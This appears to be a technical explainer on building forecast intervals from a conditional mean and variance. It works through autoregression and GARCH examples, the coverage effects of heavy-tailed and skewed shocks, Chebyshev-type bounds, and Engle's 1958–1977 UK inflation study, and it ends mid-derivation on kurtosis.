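# Forecast intervals from a conditional mean and variance in time series, and what their coverage assumes about the residuals

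## How a mean and a standard deviation become a forecast interval

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as monthly inflation, the daily change in an exchange rate or the hourly demand for electricity. A point forecast predicts the next value as a single number, without showing how far off it may be. A forecast interval gives a lower and an upper limit, with a stated probability that the future value will fall between them. Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that such a range is useful to a factory manager deciding how much stock to make, because too much stock ties up money and too little loses sales. The stated probability is the interval's nominal coverage, most often 80% or 95%. An outcome outside the limits is a miss, so a 95% interval should miss about one time in twenty.

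The classical forecast interval extends a fixed multiple of the standard deviation to each side of the mean, with both numbers taken from a model of the series. Forecasters in finance, energy and climate still use this method routinely, according to *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026). Whether the interval contains outcomes as often as intended depends on more than these two numbers.

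### The general formula

Write the value of the series at time t as

y(t) = μ(t) + σ(t)z(t).

Here μ(t) is the conditional mean, the expected value of y(t) given everything observed up to time t−1, and it serves as the point forecast. The conditional variance σ²(t) is the expected squared deviation of y(t) from μ(t), given the same information, and its square root σ(t) is the conditional standard deviation. The forecaster can compute μ(t) and σ(t) before time t, so all the remaining uncertainty comes from z(t), a random quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. The product σ(t)z(t) is the shock, the unpredictable part of y(t), and z(t) is the standardized shock. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, use this form for daily losses on financial assets and assume the z values are independent draws from one distribution.

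Let q(p) be the p-quantile of z, the number below which z falls with probability p. For a 95% interval the forecaster needs q(0.025) and q(0.975), since by definition

P[ q(0.025) ≤ z(t) ≤ q(0.975) ] = 0.95.

Multiplying through by σ(t), which is positive and so leaves the inequalities pointing the same way, and then adding μ(t), gives

P[ μ(t) + σ(t)q(0.025) ≤ y(t) ≤ μ(t) + σ(t)q(0.975) ] = 0.95.

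Those are the limits. For any other nominal coverage 1−a, the quantiles are q(a/2) and q(1−a/2).

Nothing so far requires z to be Gaussian (normal), or even symmetric. If z is skewed, the interval extends further on one side of μ(t) than on the other. If z is Gaussian, q(0.975) = 1.96 and q(0.025) = −1.96, so the 95% interval is μ(t) ± 1.96σ(t). *Prediction intervals*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, lists the Gaussian multipliers that replace 1.96 at other levels: 1.28 for 80%, 1.64 for 90%, and 2.58 for 99%.

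### An autoregression worked by hand

In a first-order autoregression each value is a fixed fraction of the one before it, plus a shock. Take the fraction to be 0.8, let the shocks be independent and Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and suppose the last observed value is 5:

y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + z(t).

The conditional mean one step ahead is 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the conditional standard deviation is 1. The 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96, or 2.04 to 5.96.

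Two steps ahead, the forecaster substitutes the equation into itself:

y(t+2) = 0.64y(t) + 0.8z(t+1) + z(t+2).

Both future shocks have mean zero, so the forecast is 0.64 × 5 = 3.2. They are independent, so their variances add to 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, and the standard deviation is 1.28. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the multiplier stays at 1.96 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 5.71. Further substitution gives the intervals for later steps.

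| Steps ahead | Forecast | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.04 to 5.96 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.28 | 0.69 to 5.71 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.57 | −1.45 to 4.72 |
| Very many | 0.00 | 1.67 | −3.27 to 3.27 |

The last row describes the series when no recent observation is available. Engle (1982) opens *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation* by contrasting the conditional variance of an autoregression, which is the variance of its shock, with the larger unconditional variance. Here the unconditional variance is 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78.

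How fast the standard deviation grows depends on the model. If the best forecast is the last value, the standard deviation grows without limit, in proportion to the square root of the horizon. Some writers have recommended this square-root rule for every series, but Chatfield warns against doing so. Five steps ahead, the rule would give this autoregression a standard deviation of 2.24 instead of 1.57, making the interval more than 40% too wide.

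### What the stated coverage needs

The 95% in the example is exact because the example stipulates everything. With a real series the forecaster has to get four things right, each of which the derivation used:

1. μ(t) is the true conditional mean.
2. σ(t) is the true conditional standard deviation at each date, and not merely a good average over many dates.
3. The quantiles come from the distribution that z actually has.
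4. z(t) is independent of the past, so that the same quantiles hold whatever has just happened.

If the shocks are Gaussian, a mean forecast that is off by half a standard deviation lowers the coverage of a 95% interval to 92%. A standard deviation that is 20% too small lowers it to 88%.

A correct model of the mean supplies the first item, and a correct model of the variance supplies the second. Neither supplies the third, and together they supply only part of the fourth. If μ(t) and σ(t) are right, z(t) has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever the past was, but its skewness or tail weight may still change from one date to the next. With only a correct mean and variance, Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that at least 74% of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Guaranteeing 95% this way requires a multiplier of 4.47.

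McNeil and Frey estimate the mean and variance equations separately from the quantiles of the shocks z. They first fit the equations as if the shocks were Gaussian, although they do not believe this. The parameter estimates still converge to the true values as the sample grows, but the shocks themselves may not be Gaussian, so McNeil and Frey estimate their quantiles in a second step. Other forecasters choose a different distribution at the outset. For example, the benchmark in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) combines a changing variance with shocks from the Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian.

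### Models for the mean and for the variance

The autoregression models the conditional mean, μ(t). It belongs to the ARMA (autoregressive moving average) family, in which μ(t) depends on past values and past shocks. The course notes *Financial Time Series* describe ARMA models as giving structure to the conditional mean, and ARCH and GARCH models as giving structure to the conditional variance.

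Until the 1980s econometric forecasters usually held the variance constant. Engle called that assumption implausible, and part of his case concerned forecast intervals, which he expected to improve if information from the past could affect the variance as well as the mean. Writing e(t) for the shock σ(t)z(t), his first-order model, ARCH(1), is

σ²(t) = ω + αe²(t−1), with ω > 0 and α ≥ 0.

ARCH stands for autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity, where heteroscedasticity means a variance that changes. A large shock in either direction directly raises the variance for the next period only. The long-run variance is finite only if α is below 1, and it then equals ω/(1 − α).

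One period is a short memory, and Engle's own applied work needed many lags. In the winter of 1984–85 his research assistant Tim Bollerslev added the previous variance to the equation, after the econometrician David Hendry had asked whether more general forms were possible. Bollerslev (2022), in *The Story of GARCH*, recalls programming it the next day. The result, generalized ARCH or GARCH(1,1), is

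σ²(t) = ω + αe²(t−1) + βσ²(t−1).

Unrolling the recursion shows that the extra term makes the variance a constant plus a weighted sum of all past squared shocks, with weights α, αβ, αβ² and so on. The long-run variance is ω/(1 − α − β), which requires α + β < 1.

In a simulation in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) sets ω = 0.075, α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, so the long-run variance is 1.5. Suppose today's variance is at that level and today's shock is a large one, 3. Tomorrow's variance is then 0.075 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.85 × 1.5 = 2.25, the standard deviation is 1.5, and the Gaussian 95% interval extends 2.94 to each side of the mean. If today's shock were zero instead, tomorrow's variance would be 1.35 and the interval would extend only 2.28 to each side.

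Many elaborations followed, but Bollerslev reports that GARCH(1,1) has been hard to beat in forecasts of new data and that applied researchers still usually choose it, even though it is "obviously not the true model".

### Shocks, residuals and forecast errors

The forecaster never observes σ(t) or z(t) and has to infer both from data. Chatfield distinguishes three quantities that are all called "error" and are easy to confuse. A shock is part of the theoretical model. A residual estimates a past shock and is an observation minus the value fitted by a model estimated on the same data. Dividing the residual by the fitted conditional standard deviation gives a standardized residual. A forecast error is the outcome minus a forecast made before the outcome was known.

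Suppose the forecaster in the autoregression example has estimated the coefficient as 0.75 when the true value is 0.8. If the value before the 5 was 5.5, the last shock was 5 − 4.4 = 0.6, but the residual is 5 − 4.125 = 0.875. The forecast for the next value is 3.75. If that value turns out to be 4.6, the new shock is 4.6 − 4 = 0.6 and the forecast error is 4.6 − 3.75 = 0.85.

The standard deviation in the interval usually comes from the residuals. The textbook section forecasts the Dow Jones index this way. The last value is 3830 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 22, so the 95% interval is 3787 to 3873. Forecast errors usually vary more than residuals do, because the coefficients are chosen to fit the same data that produce the residuals. The gap widens if the model is wrong or conditions change after the fit. Chatfield cites an experiment in which he and Julian Faraway fitted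 neural networks to a standard series of airline data. One-step forecast errors on held-out data typically had about twice the standard deviation of the errors in the fitting sample. With Gaussian errors, a 95% interval built on half the correct standard deviation covers 67% of outcomes.

Uncertainty about the coefficient is expressed by a confidence interval, which is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity such as a parameter. A forecast interval is a range for a value that has not happened yet, although some textbooks call both "confidence intervals". *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals* (Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes, 2017) gives the usual confidence interval formula for the conditional mean of a first-order autoregression. With a coefficient of 0.8, a last value of 5 and 100 observations, the standard error of the estimated mean is 5 × √(0.36/100) = 0.3. The confidence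 interval for the mean is then about 4 ± 0.59, and with 10,000 observations it would be 4 ± 0.06. The forecast interval would stay at roughly 4 ± 1.96 however long the series, because more data does not reduce the uncertainty from the next shock.

The forecast error contains both parts, so adding their variances gives a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.09) = 1.04, and the plain ±1.96 interval covers about 94% instead of 95%. Chatfield thinks this loss is usually minor next to doubt about the model itself, except in series shorter than about 50 observations. Adding the variances assumes that the estimation error is independent of the last value, which is not strictly true when both come from the same series. Beutner and colleagues show that using one series for both does not harm the confidence interval in large samples, provided that distant stretches of the series are nearly independent.

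### Average and conditional coverage

A 95% interval can have correct average coverage or correct conditional coverage. Average coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals over a whole period. Conditional coverage is stricter, because it requires the outcome at each date to have a 95% probability of falling inside its interval, given the information available then. *Conformal prediction for time series* (2020) describes the same two guarantees and calls the average one marginal coverage.

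In the autoregression, long-run coverage can differ widely from coverage given the latest observation. A forecaster who always states the interval −3.27 to 3.27, the last row of the table, will have 95% coverage in the long run. But when the last value is 5, the next one is Gaussian around 4 with standard deviation 1, and it falls inside those limits only 23% of the time. When the last value is 0, the same interval covers the next one 99.9% of the time. A forecaster can therefore tell from the latest observation when a miss is likely.

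A wrong variance has the same effect but is harder to notice. In the GARCH example, a forecaster who kept to the long-run variance of 1.5 would state a half-width of 2.40 every day. That interval covers 89% after the shock of 3 and 96% after a shock of zero. Lopez makes the general point about bank risk models that forecasts that ignore changes in the variance can be correct over a whole period and still be wrong at any given time. Detecting such forecasts requires checking whether the misses cluster, not just counting them. Christoffersen (1998) built the standard framework for this check in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*.

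## A calculated case: right mean, right variance, non-Gaussian shocks

Suppose a forecaster knows the conditional mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) exactly at every date, and the standardized shocks z(t) are independent draws from one distribution. Then only the multiplier can be wrong. The forecaster uses the Gaussian value, 1.96, but the shocks are not Gaussian.

Coverage is then the probability that z falls between −1.96 and 1.96. This probability is the same at every date, so average and conditional coverage are equal.

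Chatfield names two departures from normality that usually concern forecasters. One is heavy tails, like those of a Student t distribution, and occasional outliers can cause them. The other is asymmetry, as in an exponential distribution.

### Heavy tails: a Student t shock

The Student t distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped. Its tails are heavier when its degrees of freedom, ν, are smaller, and it approaches the Gaussian as ν grows. A moment of order r exists only if r is below ν, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Student distribution*. Kurtosis is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, so the smallest whole number ν that makes it finite is 5. The kurtosis is then 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

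The variance of a t variable T is ν/(ν − 2), which is 5/3 here. Dividing T by √(5/3) = 1.291 gives a shock z with variance 1. Bollerslev (1987), in *A Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series Model for Speculative Prices*, used this rescaled t for exchange rates and stock indices, whose tails stayed heavy even after a GARCH model had accounted for the changing variance. With 5 degrees of freedom its density is

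f(z) = 0.490 × (1 + z²/3)⁻³.

To find the coverage of a multiplier m, integrate this density from −m to m. Substituting z = √3 tan θ turns the integrand into a multiple of cos⁴θ, and the result is

P(|z| ≤ m) = (2/π) × [θ + sin θ × (cos θ + ⅔cos³θ)], where θ = arctan(m/√3).

For m = 1.96, m/√3 is 1.132 and θ is 0.847, with sine 0.749 and cosine 0.662. The bracket is 0.847 + 0.641 = 1.488, and multiplying by 2/π gives 0.947, so the nominal 95% interval covers 94.7% of outcomes. The same formula gives the coverage at other nominal levels, and solving it for m gives the multiplier that would achieve the nominal coverage.

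| Nominal coverage | Gaussian multiplier | Actual coverage | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 57.6% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 84.1% | 1.14 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 91.3% | 1.56 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 94.7% | 1.99 |
| 99% | 2.58 | 97.9% | 3.12 |
| 99.9% | 3.29 | 99.2% | 5.32 |

The Gaussian interval is too wide at 80%. At 95% its coverage is only 0.3 points too low, but the 99% interval misses twice as often as it should and the 99.9% interval eight times as often.

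The pattern follows from holding the variance at 1. The variance is the average of z², so rare large shocks contribute much of it. Shocks beyond 2.55 standard deviations make up 2.2% of draws from this t and contribute 27% of its variance, compared with 1.1% of draws and 9% of the variance under the Gaussian. The other 98% of t draws contribute only 73% of the variance, so on average they lie closer to the mean than Gaussian draws do.

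| Distance from the mean | Gaussian | Student t, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.69σ | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| 0.69σ to 2.55σ | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Beyond 2.55σ | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The boundaries in this table are the points where the two densities cross. As an interval widens from zero, its coverage under the t first exceeds its Gaussian coverage, by up to 7.6 points at 0.69σ. Between 0.69σ and 2.55σ the t has less probability than the Gaussian, so the difference shrinks. It reaches zero at about 1.89σ, and beyond that the t coverage is lower. The multiplier 1.96 happens to be just past that point, so the 95% interval's coverage is nearly the same under both distributions. The same is true with 10 or 3 degrees of freedom. With 10, the nominal 80%, 95% and 99% intervals cover 81.8%, 94.7% and 98.4%. With 3, where the kurtosis is infinite, they cover 88.7%, 95.7% and 97.9%.

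Heavy tails with a fixed variance do not require extra probability near the mean. A shock that equals ±0.8 in 98% of cases and about ±4.3 in the rest has variance 1 and a kurtosis above 7, but no values near zero. The extra central mass in the table is a property of the t distribution and others shaped like it. Statisticians have disagreed about what kurtosis measures, and *Does this kurtosis make my tail look fat?* (2014), a post from the software company SAS, sets out the two positions. Balanda and MacGillivray describe kurtosis as a movement of probability from the shoulders of a distribution into both its centre and its tails. Westfall holds that it reveals "virtually nothing about the shape of the peak" and only measures how extreme the tails are.

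The cancellation also makes this mistake hard to detect from 95% intervals alone. A count of misses would need about 30,000 forecasts for the gap between 94.7% and 95% coverage to reach two standard errors. At the 99% level, about 330 forecasts would be enough.

### Skewness: an exponential shock

An exponential variable E with P(E > x) = e⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 has mean 1 and variance 1, so z = E − 1 is a shock with mean 0 and variance 1. The shock is never below −1 and has a long upper tail.

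The lower Gaussian limit, −1.96, is therefore below every possible value, so no outcome misses on that side. An upper miss needs E > 2.96, which has probability e^(−2.96) = 0.052. Coverage is 94.8%, about as close to nominal as under the t. But all the misses are above the interval, where they happen about twice as often as the 2.5% the forecaster intended.

A factory manager who stocks up to the interval's upper limit for demand expects to run out in one period in 40 but runs out in one period in 19.

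An equal-tailed interval, with 2.5% of outcomes on each side, needs the two quantiles of z. The lower one, a, satisfies

1 − e^(−(a+1)) = 0.025, so a = −1 − ln 0.975 = −0.975.

The upper one, b, satisfies

e^(−(b+1)) = 0.025, so b = −1 − ln 0.025 = 2.689.

The correct interval runs from μ(t) − 0.975σ(t) to μ(t) + 2.689σ(t). It is 3.66σ(t) wide, 7% narrower than the Gaussian interval's 3.92σ(t), even though its upper limit is 0.73σ(t) higher. The lowest 0.96σ(t) of the Gaussian interval corresponds to standardized shocks below −1, which cannot occur. In the autoregression of the previous section, with a forecast of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the correct limits would be 3.03 and 6.69 instead of 2.04 and 5.96.

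At other levels the lower side stays empty and the upper side changes:

| Nominal coverage | Actual coverage | Misses above | Intended misses above | Correct equal-tailed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.8% | 10.2% | 10% | −0.89σ to 1.30σ |
| 95% | 94.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% | −0.97σ to 2.69σ |
| 99% | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.5% | −0.99σ to 4.30σ |

At 80% the upper limit is almost exactly right, and the excess coverage comes entirely from the lower side.

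Misses on one side are not always a mistake. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* distinguishes equal-tailed intervals, the shortest interval with a given coverage, and intervals symmetric around the point forecast. For the exponential shock, the shortest 95% interval runs from −1 to 1.996, where the density is highest. It is 3.00σ wide, and all its misses also lie above it. A forecaster who cares only about total coverage and width should prefer it. The equal-tailed interval suits a user who relies on each limit separately, such as an investor who fears losses more than gains. For such users, the paper builds the lower and upper limits separately, each with its own permitted miss rate, and takes the range between them.

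Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, trace the failure of the standard interval under non-Gaussian shocks to two separate faults. The Gaussian quantile may be wrong, and centring the interval on the point forecast may be wrong if the shocks are skewed. A larger or smaller multiplier can cure only the first. Their own method, a bootstrap, replaces the assumed distribution with the residuals:

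1. Fit the model, then centre and rescale its residuals.
2. Build an artificial series of the same length from the fitted model, drawing its shocks at random from those residuals, and estimate the model again on that series.
3. Starting from the last real observations, generate a future value with the new estimates and another randomly drawn residual.
4. Repeat many times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the generated values as the limits.

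The limits can then lie at different distances from the point forecast, and the repeated estimation accounts for uncertainty about the coefficients. In simulations that include exponential shocks, Pascual and colleagues record the shares of outcomes that fall below and above the interval, as well as its total coverage.

Residuals give little information about extremes, though, because only two or three of 100 draws lie above the 97.5% quantile. For the exponential shock, the standard error of that quantile estimated from 100 draws is about 0.62, nearly as large as the gap between the right value, 2.69, and the Gaussian 1.96. With 1,000 draws it falls to about 0.20. In a short series, the forecaster may therefore know that 1.96 is wrong but be unable to estimate the right value precisely.

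### The worst that shape can do

The t and the exponential are two choices among infinitely many. For a forecaster who knows only the mean and the variance, the floor under coverage is the 74% from Chebyshev's inequality, and the proof takes a few lines. Let I equal 1 if |z| ≥ m and 0 otherwise. Then

I ≤ z²/m²

always holds. If |z| ≥ m, the right side is at least 1, and otherwise the left side is 0 and the right side cannot be negative. Taking expected values of both sides gives

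P(|z| ≥ m) ≤ E(z²)/m² = 1/m².

For m = 1.96 the bound on misses is 26.0%.

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022) point out in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* that the bound is exact only when |z| takes no values other than 0 and m. Some series come close to this. Suppose a central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged at 74% of its meetings and otherwise moves it by a quarter of a point, up or down with equal probability. The mean change is zero and the standard deviation is 0.25 × √0.26 = 0.1275 points, so the Gaussian 95% interval is ±0.2499 points. Every change in the rate falls just outside this interval, so coverage is 74%.

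Most shocks are not like this, because values between "no change" and "a large change" are also possible. The usual way to express that is to assume that the distribution has a single peak. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, defines the condition as a density that never decreases up to some point, the mode, and never increases after it. For such distributions the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which its two authors published in 1980, gives

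P(|z| ≥ m) ≤ 4/(9m²), provided m ≥ √(8/3) = 1.63.

The variance must be finite, but the distribution need not be symmetric or have its mode at its mean. With m = 1.96, the probability of a miss is at most 11.6%, so coverage is at least 88.4%.

The factor 4/9 is easiest to see when the mode and the mean coincide. A single-peaked distribution cannot pile up probability just outside 1.96 without having at least as high a density all the way back to the peak. The cheapest way to put probability outside is therefore to spread some amount w evenly between −s and s and leave the rest exactly at zero. The variance is ws²/3, which must equal 1, so w = 3/s². The share of the evenly spread part that lies outside ±m is 1 − m/s, and the probability of a miss is

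(3/s²) × (1 − m/s).

This is largest at s = 3m/2, where it equals 4/(9m²). Ion and colleagues show that no other single-peaked distribution with its mode at the mean does worse. For m = 1.96, the worst-case distribution puts 65% of its probability at zero and spreads the other 35% evenly between −2.94 and 2.94. Vysochanskij and Petunin showed that moving the mode away from the mean does not raise the bound, and Pukelsheim proves this with elementary calculus.

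Setting the bound 4/(9m²) equal to 0.05 gives m = 2.98, a multiplier that guarantees at least 95% coverage for every single-peaked shock distribution. Pukelsheim rounds it up to the familiar rule of three standard deviations. The resulting interval is about 50% wider than the Gaussian one, whereas an interval using Chebyshev's multiplier of 4.47 would be more than twice as wide as the Gaussian.

The table sets the two calculated cases beside these limits, as percentages of outcomes that miss the Gaussian interval.

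| Nominal coverage | Intended misses | Student t | Exponential | Worst single-peaked shock | Worst shock of any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

At 95%, the worst single-peaked shape multiplies the miss rate by 2.3, which leaves coverage at about 88%. Gaussian shocks give about the same coverage when the standard deviation is 20% too small. The worst-case factor is nearly 7 at 99% and about 41 at 99.9%.

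The miss rate in one tail can also exceed its intended level by a larger factor than the total miss rate can. For a single-peaked shock, Ion and colleagues give an upper bound of 4/(9(1 + m²)) on the probability in one tail, provided m is at least 1.29. Up to 9.2% of outcomes can therefore lie above the upper limit of a 95% interval, 3.7 times the intended 2.5%. For a 99% interval the bound is 5.8%, nearly 12 times the intended 0.5%.

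## British inflation, 1958–1977: a constant variance against a changing one

In the previous section, the forecaster knew the true standard deviation at every date but assumed the wrong distribution shape for the shocks. The opposite mistake is to assume the right shape but use one standard deviation throughout when the true one changes. Engle's 1982 study of British inflation compares a constant variance with a changing one on the same 77 quarters, from the second quarter of 1958 to the second quarter of 1977.

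Engle chose inflation because of a conjecture by the economist Milton Friedman. Engle (2004) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Risk and Volatility*, that Friedman thought unpredictable inflation was a primary cause of business cycles because it discouraged firms from investing. This was plausible only if the uncertainty changed over time, and there was already some evidence that it did. American forecasters had underpredicted inflation in the early 1970s, and Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008) report in *Modelling UK Inflation Uncertainty, 1958-2006* that the median one-year-ahead forecast was wrong by more than four percentage points for five quarters in a row.

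### The price equation

Let p(t) be the quarterly change in the logarithm of the consumer price index, which is close to the quarterly inflation rate. Let P and W be the logarithms of the price index and of an index of manual wages. Engle's least squares estimate of the conditional mean is

μ(t) = 0.0257 + 0.334p(t−1) + 0.408p(t−4) − 0.404p(t−5) − 0.0559[P(t−1) − W(t−1)].

The coefficients on the fourth and fifth lags nearly cancel, so the two terms together measure how much inflation accelerated a year earlier. The last term lowers the inflation forecast when prices are high relative to wages, which keeps the real wage constant in the long run.

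The residuals have a variance of 89 × 10⁻⁶, or a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points. With a constant variance and Gaussian shocks, the 95% interval is the point forecast plus or minus 1.85 percentage points in every quarter.

The usual check on an equation for the conditional mean is whether past residuals help to predict the next one. If they do, the equation is incomplete. Engle tested for correlation at up to six lags and obtained a statistic of 4.53, far below the 5% critical value of 12.6, so the equation passed.

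### Testing the squared residuals

Uncorrelated residuals can still have predictable sizes, since a large residual may tend to follow another large one with either sign. Engle's test for this takes three steps:

1. Estimate the mean equation by least squares and save the residuals.
2. Regress the squared residuals on a constant and their own last p values.
3. Multiply the R² of that regression by the number of observations. If the variance is constant, the result follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.

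The test found nothing significant with one lag. With four lags the statistic was 15.2 on 4 degrees of freedom, and a value at least that large would occur about 0.4% of the time if the variance were constant. It implies that the last four squared residuals account for about a fifth of the variation in the current one (R² ≈ 0.2). Engle's colleague Clive Granger had devised the test to detect a different kind of model, and it turned out to be the optimal test for ARCH.

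### The variance equation

Engle suspected that four freely estimated coefficients would break the rule that none of them may be negative. He fixed their relative sizes instead, with weights that decline over the year:

σ²(t) = ω + α[0.4e²(t−1) + 0.3e²(t−2) + 0.2e²(t−3) + 0.1e²(t−4)].

Only ω and α remain to be estimated. The test statistic for α = 0 was 6.1 with 1 degree of freedom, which is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. After one round of estimation, with inflation measured in percent, the estimates were 0.19 for ω and 0.846 for α.

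If the last four residuals were all 0.5% in size, the variance is 0.19 + 0.846 × 0.25 = 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.63%. Now suppose the next residual is 2.5% in size and those after it are 0.5% again.

| Quarter | Standard deviation | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Of the large shock | 0.63% | 1.24 points |
| One later | 1.56% | 3.06 points |
| Two later | 1.39% | 2.72 points |
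| Three later | 1.19% | 2.33 points |
| Four later | 0.95% | 1.87 points |
| Five later | 0.63% | 1.24 points |

The large shock itself falls outside its interval. The equation cannot anticipate the first large shock and only widens the intervals after it.

Over the sample the estimated standard deviation ranged from 0.5% to 2.2%. Engle's average variances for two periods correspond to standard deviations of about 0.6% in the last four years of the 1960s and 1.5% from 1974 onwards. These are quarterly rates, and the uncertainty was much larger in annual terms. When Boero and colleagues re-estimated the model for the same years, the width of a 50% interval for annualized inflation varied between 2.75 and 14 percentage points.

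The variance equation also changed the point forecasts. Maximum likelihood gives quarters with a high conditional variance less weight in estimating the mean, and the coefficient on last quarter's inflation fell from 0.33 to 0.21.

### Counting the outliers

To compare the intervals, Engle counted the residuals that lay more than two standard deviations from zero, and then more than one.

| Residuals | Expected | Constant variance | ARCH |
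|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond two standard deviations, all quarters | 3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Beyond one standard deviation, 1960s | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Beyond one standard deviation, 1970s | 9 | 13 | 12 |

The outlier counts in the first row, 5 and 3, don't distinguish the two models. With 77 quarters and a 4.6% chance of an outlier in each, the count has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so neither is surprising.

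The timing is much more informative. After 63 quarters with none, all five constant-variance outliers fell in the ten quarters from the first quarter of 1974 to the second quarter of 1976, three of them in 1975. If five outliers were placed at random among 77 quarters, the chance that all of them would fall within some ten-quarter stretch is about 1 in 2,300. Only one of the five remained an outlier under ARCH, and the three ARCH outliers were more spread out.

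The counts of residuals more than one standard deviation from the forecast show the same pattern for the 1960s, when the constant variance produced half the expected number and ARCH came close to it. In the 1970s ARCH hardly helped, with 12 such residuals against 13 for the constant variance.

All of these counts are in-sample. Engle chose the form of the price equation "after some experimentation" and fitted both models to the same quarters he used to judge them. Boero and colleagues note that he did not test the variances out of sample. The study is good evidence that the variance changed, but it does not show that ARCH intervals issued in real time would have had 95% coverage.

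### Coverage when the standard deviation is wrong

The cost of a wrong standard deviation is easy to calculate if the shocks are Gaussian. Let the forecaster state a standard deviation r times the true one, so that the interval is μ(t) ± 1.96rσ(t). The outcome lies inside when |z(t)| ≤ 1.96r. Writing Φ for the Gaussian cumulative distribution function,

coverage = Φ(1.96r) − Φ(−1.96r) = 2Φ(1.96r) − 1.

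| r | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.3% |
| 0.8 | 88.3% |
| 0.9 | 92.2% |
| 1 | 95.0% |
| 1.2 | 98.1% |
| 2 | 99.99% |

A standard deviation that is 20% too small lowers coverage by 6.7 points, while one that is 20% too large raises it by only 3.1, so the two errors do not cancel.

If Engle's ARCH variances are right, the formula gives a rough estimate of the constant-variance interval's coverage. The constant standard deviation of 0.94% was about 46% too large for the late 1960s, when the interval would have covered 99.6% of outcomes. It was about 38% too small from 1974, when coverage would have been 78%.

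### A series that is half calm and half turbulent

Average coverage can hide a large difference of this kind. Suppose the shocks are Gaussian, with variance 0.25 on half the dates and 1.75 on the other half. The average variance is 1, so a forecaster who uses it for every date gives the interval μ(t) ± 1.96.

In the calm half the true standard deviation is 0.5, so the limits are 3.92 standard deviations away and the interval covers 99.99% of outcomes. In the turbulent half the standard deviation is √1.75 = 1.323, the limits are only 1.48 standard deviations away, and coverage is 86.2%. The average is 93.1%. The same calculation at other levels gives:

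| Nominal coverage | Calm half | Turbulent half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.0% | 66.7% | 82.8% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 86.2% | 93.1% |
| 99% | 100.0% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

Average coverage was also too high at 80% and too low at 99% with Student t shocks. Here the changing variance explains the pattern. If the half-width is fixed at m and the true variance v varies slightly around 1, the second derivative of coverage with respect to v has the same sign as 3 − m²/v. The variation therefore raises average coverage when m is below √3 = 1.73 and lowers it when m is above. A half-width of √3 corresponds to a nominal coverage of about 92%, so intervals near this level look almost right on average.

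Widening the interval to ±2.18 would bring average coverage to 95%, with 100% in the calm half and 90% in the turbulent half. Using the right variance for each half gives 95% coverage in both, with intervals that are on average 9% narrower than ±1.96.

Forecasters often judge intervals by the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, proportional to the outcome's distance from the nearer limit. For a 95% interval the penalty is 40 times that distance. Lower scores are better, and in the two-regime example assuming a constant variance raises the expected score by 30%.

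Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, found a smaller effect in the same direction in data on 48 economic and financial series, 28 of them European inflation rates. He built 90% intervals and set their widths from past forecast errors. Replacing the fitted, changing scale with a constant worsened the interval score by 11.9% on average, but the typical distance between actual and nominal coverage rose only from 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Coverage barely moved partly because his method also adjusts the nominal level after each hit or miss, which pulls average coverage back to its target whatever the scale.

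Inflation forecast failures still cluster in particular periods. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) tested monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Bayesian vector autoregressions were systematically overconfident. Their worst failures for the United States came in the 2008 financial crisis, and for the euro area when inflation surged after the pandemic. Simple autoregressions were generally satisfactory.

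### Why the pooled data look heavy-tailed

A changing variance also affects the distribution of the shocks taken together. Write a shock as e(t) = σ(t)z(t), with z(t) Gaussian and independent of σ(t). The fourth moment of a standard Gaussian variable is 3, so

E(e⁴) = 3E(σ⁴), and kurtosis = 3E(σ⁴)/[E(σ²)]².

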